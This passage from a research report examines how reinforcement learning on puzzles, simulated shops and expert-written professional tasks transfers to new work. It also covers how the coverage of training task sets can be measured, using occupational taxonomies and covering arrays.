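| Average | +50.7 | +3.3 | +41.5 | +3.4 |

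The models gained 40 to 50 points on average in the environments they were trained in and only 3 to 4 points in others. Results varied widely between pairs of environments. Training in SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, probably because both involve writing good search queries and picking out the relevant result. Training in BabyAI lowered the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the model coming to depend on that list and then struggling to find valid actions for itself.

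*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* also has a small test of breadth, in which models trained in two environments one after the other. Training in a second environment could lower performance elsewhere. A model trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, but only 23.0 after further training in BabyAI. Models that trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft, and 10 points higher in ALFWorld, than models that trained in the opposite order. These differences are several times larger than the average benefit that carried over from one environment to another, so a comparison of breadth that doesn't control for order could easily be wrong.

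A similar pattern appears in reasoning problems. *Breaking Barriers* compares many open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, and trains models on one domain at a time. In both cases, models improved greatly on tasks similar to the training data, but the gains carried over inconsistently to other domains and could disappear in those that need a different pattern of reasoning. The comparison of existing models is broader but less controlled, because the developers chose their own training data and methods. The training experiment led to the same conclusion, which makes the finding more credible.

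Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) had even less success in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, in one of four environments at a time: WebShop, ALFWorld, a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the model's success rate fell in environments other than the one it had just trained in. Training in ALFWorld, for example, lowered the WebShop success rate from 34.4% to 15.2% in one set of runs, whereas Xi and colleagues' models had improved at WebShop after training in ALFWorld.

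The choice of model and its starting point may both explain some of this disagreement. Llama almost never succeeded in WebShop at first, so Liu and colleagues gave it some training there before the experiment. The fall in its score therefore reflects forgetting of this recently acquired skill as well as a lack of transfer.

They also looked for features of an environment that limit the damage.

| Trained in | Average length of what the model sees (characters) | Average steps per attempt | Rank for performance in the other environments |
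|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

The two best environments give the model a lot to read and also require long plans. WebShop requires less planning, and ALFWorld gives the model less to read. Realism seems to matter less, since an abstract puzzle did better than a simulated household. But four environments are too few to establish a pattern, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative.

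They tested one of the two features directly by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is blue, to what the model saw in half of its attempts. This raised the average success rate in the other environments in all six comparisons, by about 1 to 5 percentage points. But 14 of the 15 individual scores were still lower than before training, so the extra text mostly reduced forgetting. This result may be another reason to fill a simulated company with old emails and office gossip, because a model that has to find the relevant message among many irrelevant ones can't rely on it always being in the same place.

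The breadth of earlier supervised training also affected what the model forgot. In one version of the experiment, the model first learned to imitate solutions from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. Reinforcement learning in WebShop then cut its success in ALFWorld by 22% in relative terms, compared with 58% for a model without the supervised training. But in Sokoban, which the supervised training had left out, success fell by 36% with that training and rose by 2% without it. Broad supervised training can therefore protect skills during later reinforcement learning, but it seems to make the skills it omits more vulnerable.

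### What the experiments held constant

The experiments differ in how well they separate breadth from other changes, and few involve professional work.

| Source | What varied | What stayed the same | Connection with professional work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | kinds of puzzle, 1 to 256 | training setup, with unlimited problems for every set | none |
| Xu and colleagues | environments, 50 to 85 | training procedure, but probably not the number of tasks | simulated finance and office software |
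| Chen and colleagues | variety against number of examples | training budget | financial and medical tools |
| Bai and colleagues | harnesses, 1 to 243 | set of tasks and number of training steps | one of three benchmarks |
| Xi and colleagues | which environment, one or two at a time | model and training method | none |
| Liu and colleagues | which environment, one at a time | number of training steps | none |

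None of these experiments varies the number of professions in training and then tests the model in another profession. Such an experiment would be fairly simple in principle. Keeping the total number of tasks fixed, researchers could train copies of a model on 1,200 accounting tasks, on 300 tasks from each of four professions, and on 100 tasks from each of twelve, then test all the copies in a thirteenth profession.

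If the sets shared as many tasks as possible, the experiment would need 1,200 + 3 × 300 + 8 × 100 = 2,900 different tasks. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 each, they would cost between $580,000 and $5.8 million, not counting computing. A large developer or a vendor could afford this but most universities could not, which may be why academic experiments use puzzles and simulated kitchens. The researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with different professions, because training on legal tasks may prepare a model much better for tax advice than for nursing.

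### How both sets of results can hold

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to because they concern different degrees of unfamiliarity. Liu and colleagues point out that many claims about generalization in reinforcement learning concern held-out cases from a similar set of tasks, such as shopping on a different website, rather than a move from shopping to mathematics.

Training in a single environment can be enough for new instances of a familiar type of task. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger model only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. In the harness experiment, variety brought solid gains on new combinations of known features, and a fairly small, balanced selection worked best. Zeng and colleagues tested new kinds of task, though all from one family of puzzles. Transfer was weakest when the content, the rules and the format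 of the model's actions changed together.

The experiments also differ in the number of training environments. Most of those with weak transfer trained on only one, which is also the size of the smallest training set in the puzzle experiment. To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose a new kind of task needs five skills, and each kind of task in training has a 10% chance of exercising any one of them. With N kinds of task, the chance that training exercises a given skill at least once is 1 − 0.9^N. The last column covers the case where two of the five skills never come up in the field from which the developer takes its tasks.

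| Kinds of task in training | Average share of the five skills practised | Chance that all five were practised | Average share practised if two never come up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | about 0% | 6% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.5% | 21% |
| 16 | 81% | 36% | 49% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 60% |

Practice on one kind of task would rarely help much with another, but practice on 256 kinds would help a great deal if the skills were shared. In the last column, though, adding more tasks from the same field could never raise the share above 60%, and the chance of having practised all five skills would remain zero. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether variety solves the problem, depending on whether they tested only puzzles (the third column) or a different profession (the fourth).

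Real skills aren't independent or equally common, a model may fail to combine them, and it has already learned a lot before this training starts. These complications change the numbers but probably not the general pattern.

Variety can also help by removing misleading shortcuts. In BabyAI, a model that relies on the list of actions gets the same reward as one that can work out what actions are possible. Tasks from an environment without such a list would favour the second model. This might explain why practice in BabyAI did so much harm even after practice in TextCraft, because nothing during the final stage penalised reliance on the list. Mixing the environments throughout training would have penalised it. When Xi and colleagues mixed all five, the model did well in all of them, but that left no unfamiliar environment in which to test this explanation.

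### Must training include every category of work?

People who sell training tasks disagree about how much training on some kinds of task helps with others, which affects what a developer should buy. Mercor's chief executive argues that developers must cover every category of work. His company sells tasks in many professions, so it would profit if developers agreed.

The experiments with single environments partly support his view. If practice adds 40 points in the practised environment and 3 in others, a developer that wants a good accountant should buy accounting tasks. But his view is too strong if it means that a model can't improve in a category without practising it. Zeng and colleagues' models got better at 50 kinds of puzzle they had never practised, and a model that practised searching got much better at shopping.

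Covering more categories also means fewer tasks in each when the total is fixed. A developer with 100,000 tasks could have 1,000 in each of 100 categories or 100 in each of 1,000. The harness experiment suggests that the broader option can be worse. Professions, though, differ from one another far more than versions of a harness do, so each would probably need more practice of its own. The effect of coverage also depends on what counts as a category, since a few hundred routine invoices could cover "accounting" and still leave out every exception.

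Mechanize made a more optimistic case in a 2025 essay predicting a "GPT-3 moment" for reinforcement learning. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could do many tasks it hadn't been specifically trained for when given only a few examples in its instructions. Mechanize argued that training on a sufficiently large and varied collection of environments would produce a similar general ability, so developers wouldn't need to cover every kind of work. Mechanize sells environments and has a financial interest in this view, since developers would still need to buy many of them.

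The puzzle experiment is consistent with Mechanize's prediction, since transfer kept improving up to 256 kinds of puzzle. But that improvement was within one family of problems, and training on all 400 puzzles raised scores on the broader tests by only about 3 points. Small experiments can't refute the prediction, because it concerns training at a far larger scale, but they could make it less plausible. Researchers could add more professions to the training set while keeping the total number of tasks the same, then measure performance in a profession the model hadn't practised. If performance stopped improving as professions were added, adding still more would seem unlikely to help. If it kept improving, the optimistic view would have much better support than it has now.

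Scale AI's head of product thinks generalization has basic limits. That view also suits a company that sells training data, since a model that can't extend what it has learned needs more examples. The weak-transfer experiments are consistent with such limits but don't establish them, because they used models with 3 to 8 billion weights and mostly trained on one environment. Their results may instead reflect narrow training. To find a basic limit, researchers would need to increase variety until it stopped helping, then rule out other explanations, such as badly chosen difficulty or too little practice per task. The flattening in EnvFactory's results doesn't meet that standard.

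However varied its training, a model can't infer private information such as a company's internal exchange rate and has to look it up. It's less clear whether the habit of checking carries over to unfamiliar tasks, and the results so far aren't encouraging. Xi and colleagues had a language model classify their trained models' failures. In every environment, familiar or not, more than 10% of the failures involved holding on to an early conclusion without checking it. But each of those models had trained in only one environment, and many of the tasks probably gave it little reason to check.

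## What has training on professional tasks achieved?

Most of the experiments on breadth used puzzles, games or simulated tools. Several companies, most of which also sell training tasks, have trained models on tasks that lawyers, bankers and other professionals wrote. The models nearly always did better on new tasks afterwards, although many of the new tasks closely resembled the training tasks.

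### New assignments in the same professions

APEX-Agents tests long assignments in corporate law, investment banking and management consulting, with 160 tasks in each. Its maker, Mercor, also sells training tasks of the same kind. According to Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents*, the tasks take place in 33 worlds with an average of more than 160 files each, and each task would take a professional about 1.8 hours. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the rubric, which usually has about four.

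Mercor has published results from three training runs. In January 2026, the training company Applied Compute trained GLM 4.6, an open Chinese model, on 874 of Mercor's tasks from 50 worlds. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026), in *Expert data drives model performance*, report that the pass rate nearly doubled from 3.8%, and tripled in corporate law, though the trained model still failed more than nine out of ten attempts. Foody et al. expect more data to keep raising scores because the gains during training were almost linear. That is plausible for a model with so much room to improve, but Mercor sells the data and is extrapolating from one run.

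A second run in February used almost 2,000 tasks and produced a model that passed 26.6% of the corporate law tasks, the best result in law at the time. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this result to the larger data set. But this run started from a newer model, GLM 4.7, so we can't tell how much the extra tasks contributed. The model was also tested with different harnesses before and after training. This may not have inflated the gain, since the harness used before training was more elaborate, and more elaborate harnesses often raise scores.

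The third run is easier to interpret. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reports that training on 1,928 tasks raised the pass rate of Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion weights, from 16.11% to 27.29%. None of the prompts or worlds in the training set appear in the test, and the 11-point gain is well above the 1 to 3 points by which single runs of the test vary. The large model improved most in consulting, while a model with 35 billion weights trained on the same tasks improved most in law, so the profession that benefits most depends on the model as well as on the data.

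Mercor also tested both models in OpenCode, a harness where they had to write code and handle files instead of using the office tools from training. Most of the improvement remained, especially for the smaller model, which had come to rely on code during training. Both models also did better on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, and the smaller one improved more. This is fairly good evidence that the models learned more than how to use one harness, but the main test still used new assignments from professions they had practised.

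Mercor concludes that the data mattered more than the training algorithm. The best single change to the algorithm added 3.9 points, compared with 10 to 12 points from training as a whole. But the algorithm experiments all used the same tasks, so they measure only the effect of the algorithm. To measure the effect of the choice of tasks, Mercor would have to change the tasks and keep the algorithm the same. Comparisons between runs also need care because repairs to the harness had raised the smaller model's average reward by about six points before any training.

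The 3.9-point change is relevant to rare cases. The original setting gave every token in a batch the same weight, so tasks with long rollouts dominated the update. Rollouts ranged from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, so one could count 64 times as much as another. The new setting gives each task's group of rollouts equal weight. Without it, a rare case that takes only a few steps would make up an even smaller share of the update than of the tasks.

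Handshake AI, which competes with Mercor, showed APEX-Agents to investment bankers, who found its banking tasks oversimplified and some of its rubrics too incomplete to rule out unusable work. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 17% of those banking tasks require a file as output. Its own 100 tasks include building a financial model in a spreadsheet and preparing a presentation for a client. Bankers needed an average of five hours per task, and the rubrics average 150 criteria each.

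Lau and colleagues used a variant of GRPO to train two small models on 80 of these tasks, then tested them on the other 20. The smaller model's score rose from 1% to 13% of the available points, and the larger one's from 3% to 12%. Before training, the models could hardly do the work at all. The trained models used tools more often, so part of the gain may come from learning to operate the software and produce a file. That would help with every task, whether routine or exceptional.

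Lau and colleagues chose their 20 test tasks at random out of 100, so most are new examples of kinds of work the model had trained on. The 100 tasks cover 26 kinds of work, ten of which have only one task each. A random split would put about two of those ten tasks in the test set, leaving the model with no training on those kinds of work. Two tasks are far too few to show how well it handles unfamiliar kinds of work, and the published scores don't separate them from the rest.

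### Checking instead of trusting

One of Mercor's examples shows what a model can learn from such practice. In this simulated assignment, a lawyer has to find out whether an S corporation's payouts comply with the tax rules. An S corporation is an American company whose shareholders pay the tax on its profits. Every share must carry the same rights to payouts, and the law limits who can own shares. The files include the shareholder agreements, a schedule of payouts and a copy of the relevant law.

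Before training, GLM 4.6 listed the files, read the schedule and the tax returns, and wrote a professional-looking memo saying the company was substantially in compliance. It had found the ownership stakes and the payments but assumed they matched. After training, it spent nine steps reading the tax law and ran several short programs to check the payments. It found that one shareholder had received too much in 2022 and 2024, and that a transfer to one individual broke a rule about who can be a shareholder.

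The overpayment is easy to miss. Suppose the company pays out $1,000,000 and a shareholder with 30% of the shares receives $340,000. Nothing on the schedule looks wrong until somebody multiplies the total by 30% and finds that the payment is $40,000 too high. Under American tax regulations, though, unequal payments don't by themselves end a company's S status if its governing documents give every share the same rights, so a careful lawyer would also read the shareholder agreements.

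The untrained model skipped a check, as models did in many of the APEX-Accounting failures. A model that learns in training to compare figures instead of using them unchecked can catch an overpayment even if no training task contained one. But this is a single example that the seller of the data chose, and it doesn't show how often the trained model makes such checks.

The February run provides broader evidence of changed habits. The trained model ran code in 98% of its attempts, compared with 19% for GLM 4.7. It also averaged 43 steps instead of 72, partly because GLM 4.7 often repeated failed actions. But the trained model used about four times as many tokens because it found and read more of the large files it needed. These habits probably help with unusual cases, but Foody and colleagues don't report results for them separately.

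### From one simulated shop to other software

Corecraft is a simulated online shop for computer parts, where a model answers customers' questions and handles orders, returns and warranties. Surge AI, which sells such environments, trained GLM 4.6 on 1,000 Corecraft tasks and held out another 150, chosen at random. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pass rate on the held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. These tasks use the same shop, tools and policies as the training tasks, so at most they test new combinations of familiar features.

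Three tests from other groups were less similar to the training tasks.

| Test | What the model has to do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, parallel calls | make several tool calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | serve customers of a different shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | complete 108 long tasks with 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

Toolathlon is the least similar, with tasks such as managing servers and marking students' assignments. The model solved 17.6% of its tasks in all three attempts, up from 9.3% before training. Tasks it solved every time made up about half of its average score before training and about two-thirds afterwards. The model became more capable and more consistent, and consistency matters to an employer who has to decide which work to check.

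The training transferred better here than in most of the experiments that trained a model in a single environment. One possible reason is that GLM 4.6 is much larger, with 357 billion weights compared with 3 to 8 billion for the models in those experiments. Another is that the outside tests all require the model to use tools, as Corecraft does, so they have more in common with the training than a crafting game has with a shop.

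Mehta and colleagues believe that the quality, diversity and realism of the environment explain the transfer. Corecraft contains awkward details, such as conflicting timestamps and a search tool that returns only ten orders without indicating that there are more. But the researchers trained on only one version of the shop, so a simpler one with complete search results might have produced the same gains. They leave that comparison to future work.

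### When training leaves out the rules

A later study from Surge AI gives the clearest evidence about coverage. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained five copies of an open NVIDIA model, each on a different set of tasks. The sets covered programming, requests with many requirements, tool use in simulated companies, charts, and documents. Scores on 12 tests in the same fields as the training rose by 4.5 to 13.8 percentage points. Surge AI built four of the 12 tests and sells tasks like those in all five training sets.

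AutomationBench, a test from the software company Zapier, is particularly useful because two of the trained models were tested on it. It has 600 office tasks in six departments, including finance and sales. The model has to work with email, chat, spreadsheets and other software, and the rule that governs a task may be in a message that the request doesn't mention. One of the two models was trained to use tools in simulated companies, and the other only to answer questions about PDF documents.

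| Training | Passed | Broke at least one rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 14.8% → 27.5% | 37.3% → 32.5% | 47.9% → 40.0% |
| Documents | 13.5% → 21.5% | 34.7% → 40.0% | 51.8% → 38.5% |

The last column is based on the assumption that the model can't pass a task if it breaks a rule. The starting figures differ because the two training runs used slightly different versions of the model.

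Training on documents raised the pass rate by 8.0 points, although the model had not practised with email or spreadsheets. It had learned to look up values in documents, and in one task it did the same in unfamiliar software. The task was to convert invoices to dollars at the latest available exchange rates and record them in a tracker. The untrained model couldn't find the tracker, so it used rates from memory and logged the wrong amounts in a new spreadsheet. The trained model searched for a list of files, found the tracker with its dated rates, and used the latest ones.

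The same training also raised the share of tasks with a broken rule from 34.7% to 40.0%, while training on tool use lowered it from 37.3% to 32.5%. A likely reason is the difference in rewards. For the document tasks, the reward was

R = (c + 0.5a) / 1.5,

where c is the share of criteria that the answer meets, and a is 1 if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise. This reward encourages complete and accurate answers, but the document tasks gave the model no chance to practise avoiding forbidden actions in office software. The rubrics for tool use listed things that the model must not change. If it changed one, or did something harmful that nobody had requested, the reward was

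R = 0.25c − 0.25,

which is never above zero. A model that met every requirement but sent a forbidden email therefore earned 0. A model that met only half the requirements and broke no rules earned 0.5.

Both kinds of training taught the model to find more of the information it needed, but only training on tool use rewarded it for finding out what the company had forbidden. In one finance task, the model had to send clients statements according to the company's usual policy. The untrained model didn't open the inbox, where a manager had set a minimum balance for statements. It defaulted to standard practice and sent two statements, one for a balance below the minimum. After training on tool use, the model read the policy first and sent only the correct statement.

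The last column of the table suggests why a model can get better at its work and break more rules at the same time. With document training, the share of tasks that neither passed nor broke a rule fell by 13.3 points, while the share that passed rose by 8.0 points and the share that broke a rule rose by 5.3. The untrained model probably often stopped before it could break a rule. Training took it further into the work but didn't teach it to look for the rules consistently enough. After document training, it still ignored both the inbox and the chat in 56.8% of tasks, compared with 41.2% after tool-use training.

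This is a strong argument for covering the separate steps of a job, including checking what is forbidden. A buyer who looked only at the pass rate would think document training had succeeded completely. The comparison doesn't prove that the missing prohibitions caused the difference, because the two sets also differ in subject, software and task length.

The training on requests with many requirements suggests that a model can improve broadly without getting better at handling some exceptions. On one of Surge AI's tests, the share of fully correct answers rose by 17.9 points for requests with unstated requirements, but by only 0.7 points for conditional instructions, such as doing something only if a certain fact is true. Of the groups tested, conditional instructions are the most like exceptions to a rule. There were only 19 of them, and the 95% interval for the change runs from −11.2 to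 +10.5 points, so the true effect could be a substantial gain or loss.

This training also lowered the model's success rate on one unusual formatting instruction from 56.9% to 33.3%, although its average score on the test rose. The instruction required each line to start further to the right than the last. The model had become more cautious about formatting, which usually helped it follow instructions, but in this case it more often put the text in a code block. The markers around the block weren't indented, so they broke the pattern.

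### New companies and new legal regimes

A small study of listed European property companies measures more directly how a model performs as the test tasks become less like the training tasks. The rules for these companies differ by country. For example, a French company with SIIC tax status has to pay out most of its recurring income, while Aroundtown, registered in Luxembourg, does not. A model that applies the French rule to Aroundtown will be wrong even if it reads every figure correctly.

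Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), in *From Numbers to Judgment*, trained the 9-billion-weight model Qwen3.5-9B on 70 examples. They then tested it on new companies under legal regimes covered in training and on companies under regimes left out of training. The table shows how many percentage points training added to its scores.

| Task | New companies | New regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Find the right measure of earnings | +9.3 | +9.3 |
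| Identify the main adjustment to earnings | +9.5 | +10.0 |
| Calculate the property yield | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| Assess loan covenants | +40.4 | 0.0 |
| Classify the dividend policy | +16.2 | +2.5 |
| All tasks | +15.2 | +4.3 |

A covenant is a condition in a loan agreement, such as a limit on debt relative to the value of the company's buildings. The model became much better at assessing covenants for new companies but did not improve at all under new regimes, where its gain on dividend policies also mostly disappeared. On the first two tasks, it improved as much under new regimes as it did for new companies, so distance from the training tasks reduces transfer more for some skills than for others.

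The study is too small to determine the size of these differences. Each result comes from seven new companies or from five under new regimes, with three attempts per company, and Taghavi and Bhavani treat changes of less than about 7 points as showing only the direction of an effect. They were also testing their own system. They wrote part of the answer key, although an outside expert wrote the rest without seeing the models' answers.

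The 70 examples include five invented covenant breaches, because breaches are rare. The yes-or-no answer about a breach was worth 45% of the marks on a covenant task. Without any breaches in training, a model could have earned all of those marks by always answering "no". Taghavi and Bhavani didn't train a copy without the five cases, so we don't know whether those cases contributed to the 40.4-point gain. The model may have improved mainly by learning to identify a covenant and state its limit correctly.

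### Ordinary and exceptional quarters

SMB Bench tests the same work under ordinary and exceptional conditions. A model buys fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler over a 90-day quarter. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) ran six businesses under three conditions that look identical to the model on the first day. The first is a normal quarter. In the second, customers who are undersupplied order less in later weeks. The third adds a supplier who becomes unreliable on day 21.

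| Buyer | Average profit, normal quarters | Average profit, the other two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed buying rule | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $7,745 | −$8,426 |

The fixed rule is a simple program that doesn't change its strategy when conditions change. Claude Opus 5.5 almost matched it in normal quarters but earned about $7,900 less in the others. Results from normal quarters alone would have hidden most of the difference. But Bansal and colleagues selected conditions that measurably hurt a buyer who ignores them, so the gap doesn't represent an average business.

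The models often failed to act on problems they had identified. Nine models completed 323 quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 69 of these quarters, the model wrote that its own short deliveries were reducing orders. In just 12 of those 69, it also protected all its customers within three days by instructing the simulator to cover any shortage with local purchases.

Bansal and colleagues work at Oro AI, the company that created the benchmark. They trained Qwen3.8-27B on situations from four of the businesses, used the fifth for development, and saved the sixth for a final test. The sixth business was not used in training, but the simulator and the three conditions were the same as in training. They compared the trained and untrained models over 12 quarters each, with the same instructions.

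Training made the model more consistent. It withdrew protection from customers 1.0 times per quarter instead of 5.8, and the number of quarters with a loss of more than $10,000 fell from three to one. The model recognised the effects of empty shelves about as often as before (85.6%, compared with 84.7%), so training seems to have affected its actions more than its knowledge. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the increase could be due to chance. The trained model still lost an average of $4,495 per quarter. It held too little stock and made up for it with emergency purchases at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

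An earlier attempt shows a risk of practising one step separately. Bansal and colleagues first trained a model only to decide how many onions to reorder after running out. Its reward for that decision rose, but profit over the quarter fell. The grader didn't account for the delivery charges that products on the same truck share, or for the cash each purchase uses, which the business may need for something else. Training on a subtask needs a grader that accounts for effects on the rest of the job, or some practice on the whole job as well.

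### The missing comparison

The gains in these studies are good evidence that training on professional tasks helps. But none of the studies compares training with and without edge cases on task sets of equal size, so it is unclear how much the edge cases contributed, if at all.

The closed-month experiment described earlier would test one exception. A version with many kinds of exception should also control for difficulty. Researchers could build three sets of 1,000 tasks that share 900 tasks and differ in the other 100.

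| Set | The other 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| Routine | ordinary assignments |
| Edge cases | the same assignments, each with one fact changed so that the usual procedure fails |
| Hard routine | ordinary assignments that the starting model fails as often as the edge cases |

In the S-corporation assignment, for example, the routine version would have correct payouts and the edge-case version would have one payment that is $40,000 too high. The third set, made up of hard routine tasks, is necessary because difficult tasks may teach a model more than easy ones, whether or not they are rare. Without it, researchers could mistake the benefit of harder practice for a benefit of edge cases.

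They would again train several copies on each set for the same number of steps. The tests would use new worlds and contain exceptions of the kinds in training, exceptions of other kinds, and ordinary versions of the same assignments. The ordinary versions would show whether the model had started to find problems that don't exist, for example by refusing to approve a company whose payouts are correct.

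If the copies trained on edge cases did better only on the exceptions they were trained on, developers would have good reason to buy tasks for each important kind of exception. If they also did better on other exceptions, a varied sample might be enough. If the copies trained on hard routine tasks handled exceptions just as well, developers could concentrate on difficulty and worry less about rare situations.

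The test sets would have to be fairly large. Suppose two copies get 40% and 50% of the exceptions right, with one attempt at each. With 400 exceptions, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 points if the results are independent, so a 10-point difference would be clear. With only 20 exceptions, the number of held-out tasks in BankerToolBench, the standard error would be about 16 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

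The three training sets need 1,200 different tasks, and 400 tests of each type would add 1,200 more. At $200 to $2,000 each, the 2,400 tasks would cost between $480,000 and $4.8 million. Vendors could spend less by labelling tasks they already own. Surge AI, for instance, could replace the tool-use tasks in which a prohibition matters with similar tasks without one, and then count the broken rules in AutomationBench.

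Taghavi and Bhavani could run the cheapest version of this experiment by replacing the five covenant breaches in their training data with five ordinary cases and training again. They would need more companies with real breaches for the test, but the training should take little compute, since the original run used only one graphics processor.

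## How can the coverage of a task set be measured?

A developer who wants to add rare cases to a task set first has to find out what it already contains. Some measures of coverage count the occupations the tasks involve, while others count the individual rules a model has to apply. The same tasks can score high on one measure and very low on another, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what it counts.

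### Occupations and activities

The coarsest measures count the occupations a task set covers. O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations, lists the tasks that make up each one. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) uses it to classify 43 benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, using two trees. One tree divides work into 23 job families, such as business and financial operations, then into occupations, then into 5,806 descriptions of computer tasks. The other divides work into skills, with 41 activities, such as getting information, at the finest level. A language model assigned the benchmark tasks (or a sample, for the larger benchmarks) to branches of both trees, and its assignments matched those of human annotators about 90% of the time.

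Coverage is then

c = (number of different branches that the tasks reach) / (number of branches in the tree).

Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of domains and 85.4% of skills. GDPval, an OpenAI test that compares models' work with that of industry experts, covers 47.8% of domains and 58.5% of skills with only 220 tasks.

The domain figures exactly match 13 and 11 of the 23 job families, so a "domain" seems to be a whole family. One task is enough to cover a family, and most tasks belong to more than one family. Wang and colleagues had only nine tasks for the Remote Labor Index, but those tasks cover 21.7% of domains, or five families.

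The share of tasks in each field is more informative. Law accounts for 0.3% of the examples that Wang and colleagues mapped, although they classify 70% of legal work as digital. Management accounts for 1.4%, although 88% of its work is digital. Law's share is probably higher now, because their list doesn't include newer tests such as Harvey LAB.

Even the finest level of the domain tree is too coarse to show whether a task set includes edge cases. One item at that level is "prepare adjusting journal entries". Accountants make these entries at the end of a month, for example to record electricity that the company has used but not yet paid for. A thousand tasks with routine electricity bills would cover this item as fully as a set that also includes disputed bills and months whose books are already closed.

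Broad categories can also make a small task set look comprehensive. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) grouped work into five skills (data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design) and chose tasks for each. They estimated that the 16 tasks represented 287 occupations and 71.9% of the daily work in those occupations. This is a reasonable way to pick tasks for a study of how people and models work, but a vendor could use the same reasoning to claim that 16 tasks cover most office jobs.

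Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, object that a benchmark can be named after a profession while sampling only a small part of its work. They sort O\*NET's task descriptions into 18 activities that recur across occupations, such as analysis and record-keeping. They also recommend reporting the conditions of the work, what the worker must produce, and which part of that output the score covers. This makes benchmarks easier to compare, but 18 activities are far too few to distinguish ordinary invoices from exceptional ones. Occupational measures are useful mainly for finding professions that a task set omits entirely.

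### Combinations of conditions

Four invoices can include all 20 values in the invoice table from the first section, but they cover only 0.4% of its 1,024 combinations. Covering arrays provide levels of coverage between covering every value and covering every combination. A covering array of strength t is a list of cases in which, for any t attributes, every combination of their values occurs at least once. At strength 2, the list contains every pair of values from different attributes, such as a closed month with a foreign supplier or an illegible document with a reduced tax rate.

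The invoice table has five attributes, which form ten pairs. Each pair of attributes has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 160 pairs of values in total. One invoice contains ten of them, so covering all 160 takes at least 16 invoices, and 16 well-chosen ones are enough. However, those 16 invoices contain only 25% of the 640 triples of values. The table shows the highest coverage possible with sets of different sizes.

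| Invoices | Values (20) | Pairs (160) | Triples (640) | Combinations of four values (1,280) | Complete invoices (1,024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 25% | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 25% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% | 6.3% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% |

At the usual price per task, 16 invoices chosen to cover every pair would cost $3,200 to $32,000, a sixty-fourth of the cost of all 1,024. Choosing the invoices carefully helps much more with pairs than with triples. Sixteen random invoices would contain, on average, about 64% of the pairs and about 22% of the triples, which is almost as many triples as the chosen 16 contain.

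Pairwise coverage is therefore a good way to include exceptions that depend on two conditions, such as the internal exchange rate for a sister company's foreign invoice. It is much less reliable when an exception depends on three. Suppose a corporate group uses the market rate instead when such an invoice belongs to a month whose books have closed. The 16 invoices would have only a one-in-four chance of including any particular combination of these three conditions. They might include a sister company's foreign invoice for an open month and its domestic invoice for a closed month, and a model could handle both without learning the exception.

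Hu and colleagues use a covering array of strength 2 for TEV, their environments with progress rewards. They label each environment on 19 attributes and, for each of the 171 pairs of attributes, require every valid combination of values to occur in at least one environment. To fill the gaps, they repeatedly choose the task generator, random seed and size that would add the most missing combinations. They count an environment toward coverage only if it has passed their quality checks.

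The requirement is meant to prevent "template locking", in which each value is common enough by itself but the values appear together in only a few fixed patterns. For example, a set of 1,000 invoices could be split evenly by currency and by supplier type, yet every invoice from a sister company could be in the company's own currency. Counting each attribute separately would not reveal that the internal-rate exception was missing.

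Measures of balance have this weakness. One that Hu and colleagues report is

balance = exp(H) / K, where H = −Σ p_i ln p_i,

with p_i the share of environments in category i and K the number of categories. The score is 1 if all categories are the same size. It can be high even when they are quite unequal. TEV scores 0.89 across three broad categories, although one of them contains 664 of the 1,170 environments, or 57%.

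How informative a covering array is depends on its attributes. Some of the 19, such as the type of licence and the version of the generator, have little to do with the work. Hu and colleagues consider the important ones to be those that change what the model has to do, such as the kind of damage to the files, the stage of the job and the tools it needs. A vendor could report thousands of covered pairs using attributes that make no difference to the work. Increasing the array's strength also doesn't account for attributes that were left off the list.

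### Rules that come up during the work

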